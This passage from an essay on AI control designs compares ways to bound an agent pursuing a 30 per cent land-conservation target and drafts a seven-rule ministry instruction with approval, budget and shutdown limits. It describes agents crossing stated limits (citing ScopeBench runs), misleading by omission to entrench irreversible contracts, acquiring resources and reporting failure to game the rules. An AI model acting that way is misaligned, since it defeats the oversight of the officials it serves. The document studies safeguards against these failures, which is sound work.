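Requiring human approval for irreversible acts addresses entrenchment, and honest reporting cannot replace that requirement. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) notes that a truthful message can omit crucial information, so its design restricts irreversible acts separately from lying. For example, a system could accurately tell a minister that a contract protects 400 hectares of forest without mentioning that no later government can end the contract.

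The table compares the designs on all four pressures.

| Design | Overshoot | Margin | Acquisition | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band on the result | Prevents it if the agent can control the result | Replaces extra land with pressure for predictability | Useful for control | Can reward it |
| Doubly bounded satisficer | Allows it in some outcomes | Needs none | Allows it | Allows it |
| Aspiration set using probabilities | Limits it if the user sets a ceiling | Stops at the stated probability | Depends on the safety criteria | Depends on the safety criteria |
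| Quantilizer | Rare if rare in the trusted range | Same | Same | Same |
| Costs for effort and side effects | Limits it by price | Limits it by price | Limits what the cost counts | Limits it if lost options count |
| External limits | Budget | Confidence level | Budget and a ban on fundraising | Human approval |

No design in the table is satisfactory in all four columns, but several can be combined. The strongest combination is a required probability of success, a choice among ordinary plans, and external limits on whatever the first two don't constrain.

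### An instruction for 30 per cent

Take the usual region, with 18.45 per cent of its land conserved, a standard deviation of 2 points and a cost of $2 million a point. A ministry could give a system this instruction:

> Help the region conserve at least 30 per cent of its land by 31 December 2030, in areas that meet all the conditions of Target 3.
>
> 1. A plan is good enough if it has a 95 per cent chance of success, based on the independent survey team's error estimates. Do not look for a higher chance.
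> 2. Add no more than 15 percentage points yourself. Do not discourage anyone else from conserving more.
> 3. Spend no more than $30 million, all from the ministry's account. Do not raise money, own land or try to change the target.
> 4. Consider only the kinds of plan that the ministry has reviewed. Discard those that break these rules or lack the consent of the people with rights to the land, and choose one of the rest at random.
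> 5. Get written approval before any act that nobody could undo within a year. State who could undo it, how, and who might lose by it.
> 6. If no plan qualifies, report the best chance available within these rules and wait. If a case is unlike any the ministry has reviewed, ask.
> 7. Stop on 31 December 2030. By then, end every programme you have started or hand it over to the ministry.

Fifteen points bring the expected share to 33.45 per cent, which gives a 0.958 chance of success. The second rule caps the system's own contribution instead of the region's total, so it gives the system no reason to interfere with the village and its forest. The fourth rule borrows from quantilizers by choosing at random among the plans that qualify. If one in ten of the reviewed plans qualifies, the chosen plan is at most ten times as likely to have a hidden fault as a plan picked at random from all those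 reviewed. Choosing at random also removes the incentive to push costs onto anyone the cost term leaves out.

The ministry gives up some reliability, since the plan will fail about one time in 24. Spending another $5.5 million would raise the chance of success to 0.999, but the rules don't allow it. If the survey team raised σ from 2 to 2.2, the best available chance would be about 0.94, and the system would have to stop and report. Many ministers would accept 0.94, and they may do so under the instruction, but the system can't make that decision for them.

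This design is also slower. If the system needs 300 agreements with landowners, a third of them require approval, and an official can examine two a week, the approvals take 50 weeks. An official who hurries may start signing without reading, in which case the fifth rule would protect nobody. The plan will probably cost more than the cheapest one, and the land will be easier to release after 2030 than conservationists would like.

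People can enforce some of these rules whether or not the system accepts them. A bank can refuse payments above $30 million, a land registry can reject contracts that lack an official's signature, and the ministry can cancel the system's access to computers on the final day. The survey team keeps control of σ. But nobody can easily enforce the ban on lobbying, the duty to disclose who might lose by a contract, or the duty to reveal every programme the system has started. Those rules depend on the system accepting limits that aren't part of its target of "at least 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent chance".

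The final day is a case of the shutdown problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defines this as the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when told to, tries neither to prevent nor to cause the order, and otherwise does its job well. Many researchers have found this hard. The sixth rule carries a similar risk. If an honest report of failure counts as an acceptable result, a system indifferent between acceptable results could report failure immediately, so independent planners would have to check that no qualifying plan exists.

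The opposite failure is more dangerous. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) estimated that agents crossed a stated limit in 13 to 66 per cent of runs, depending on the model, when they couldn't reach their goal within it. They treat this range as an upper bound for tasks that do have a permitted solution. The system would face the same situation in a region where σ has just risen to 2.2, because it couldn't quite reach its target without breaking a written rule. The ministry should therefore rely on the bank and the registry wherever it can, and audit the system's work most closely when the target is only just out of reach.
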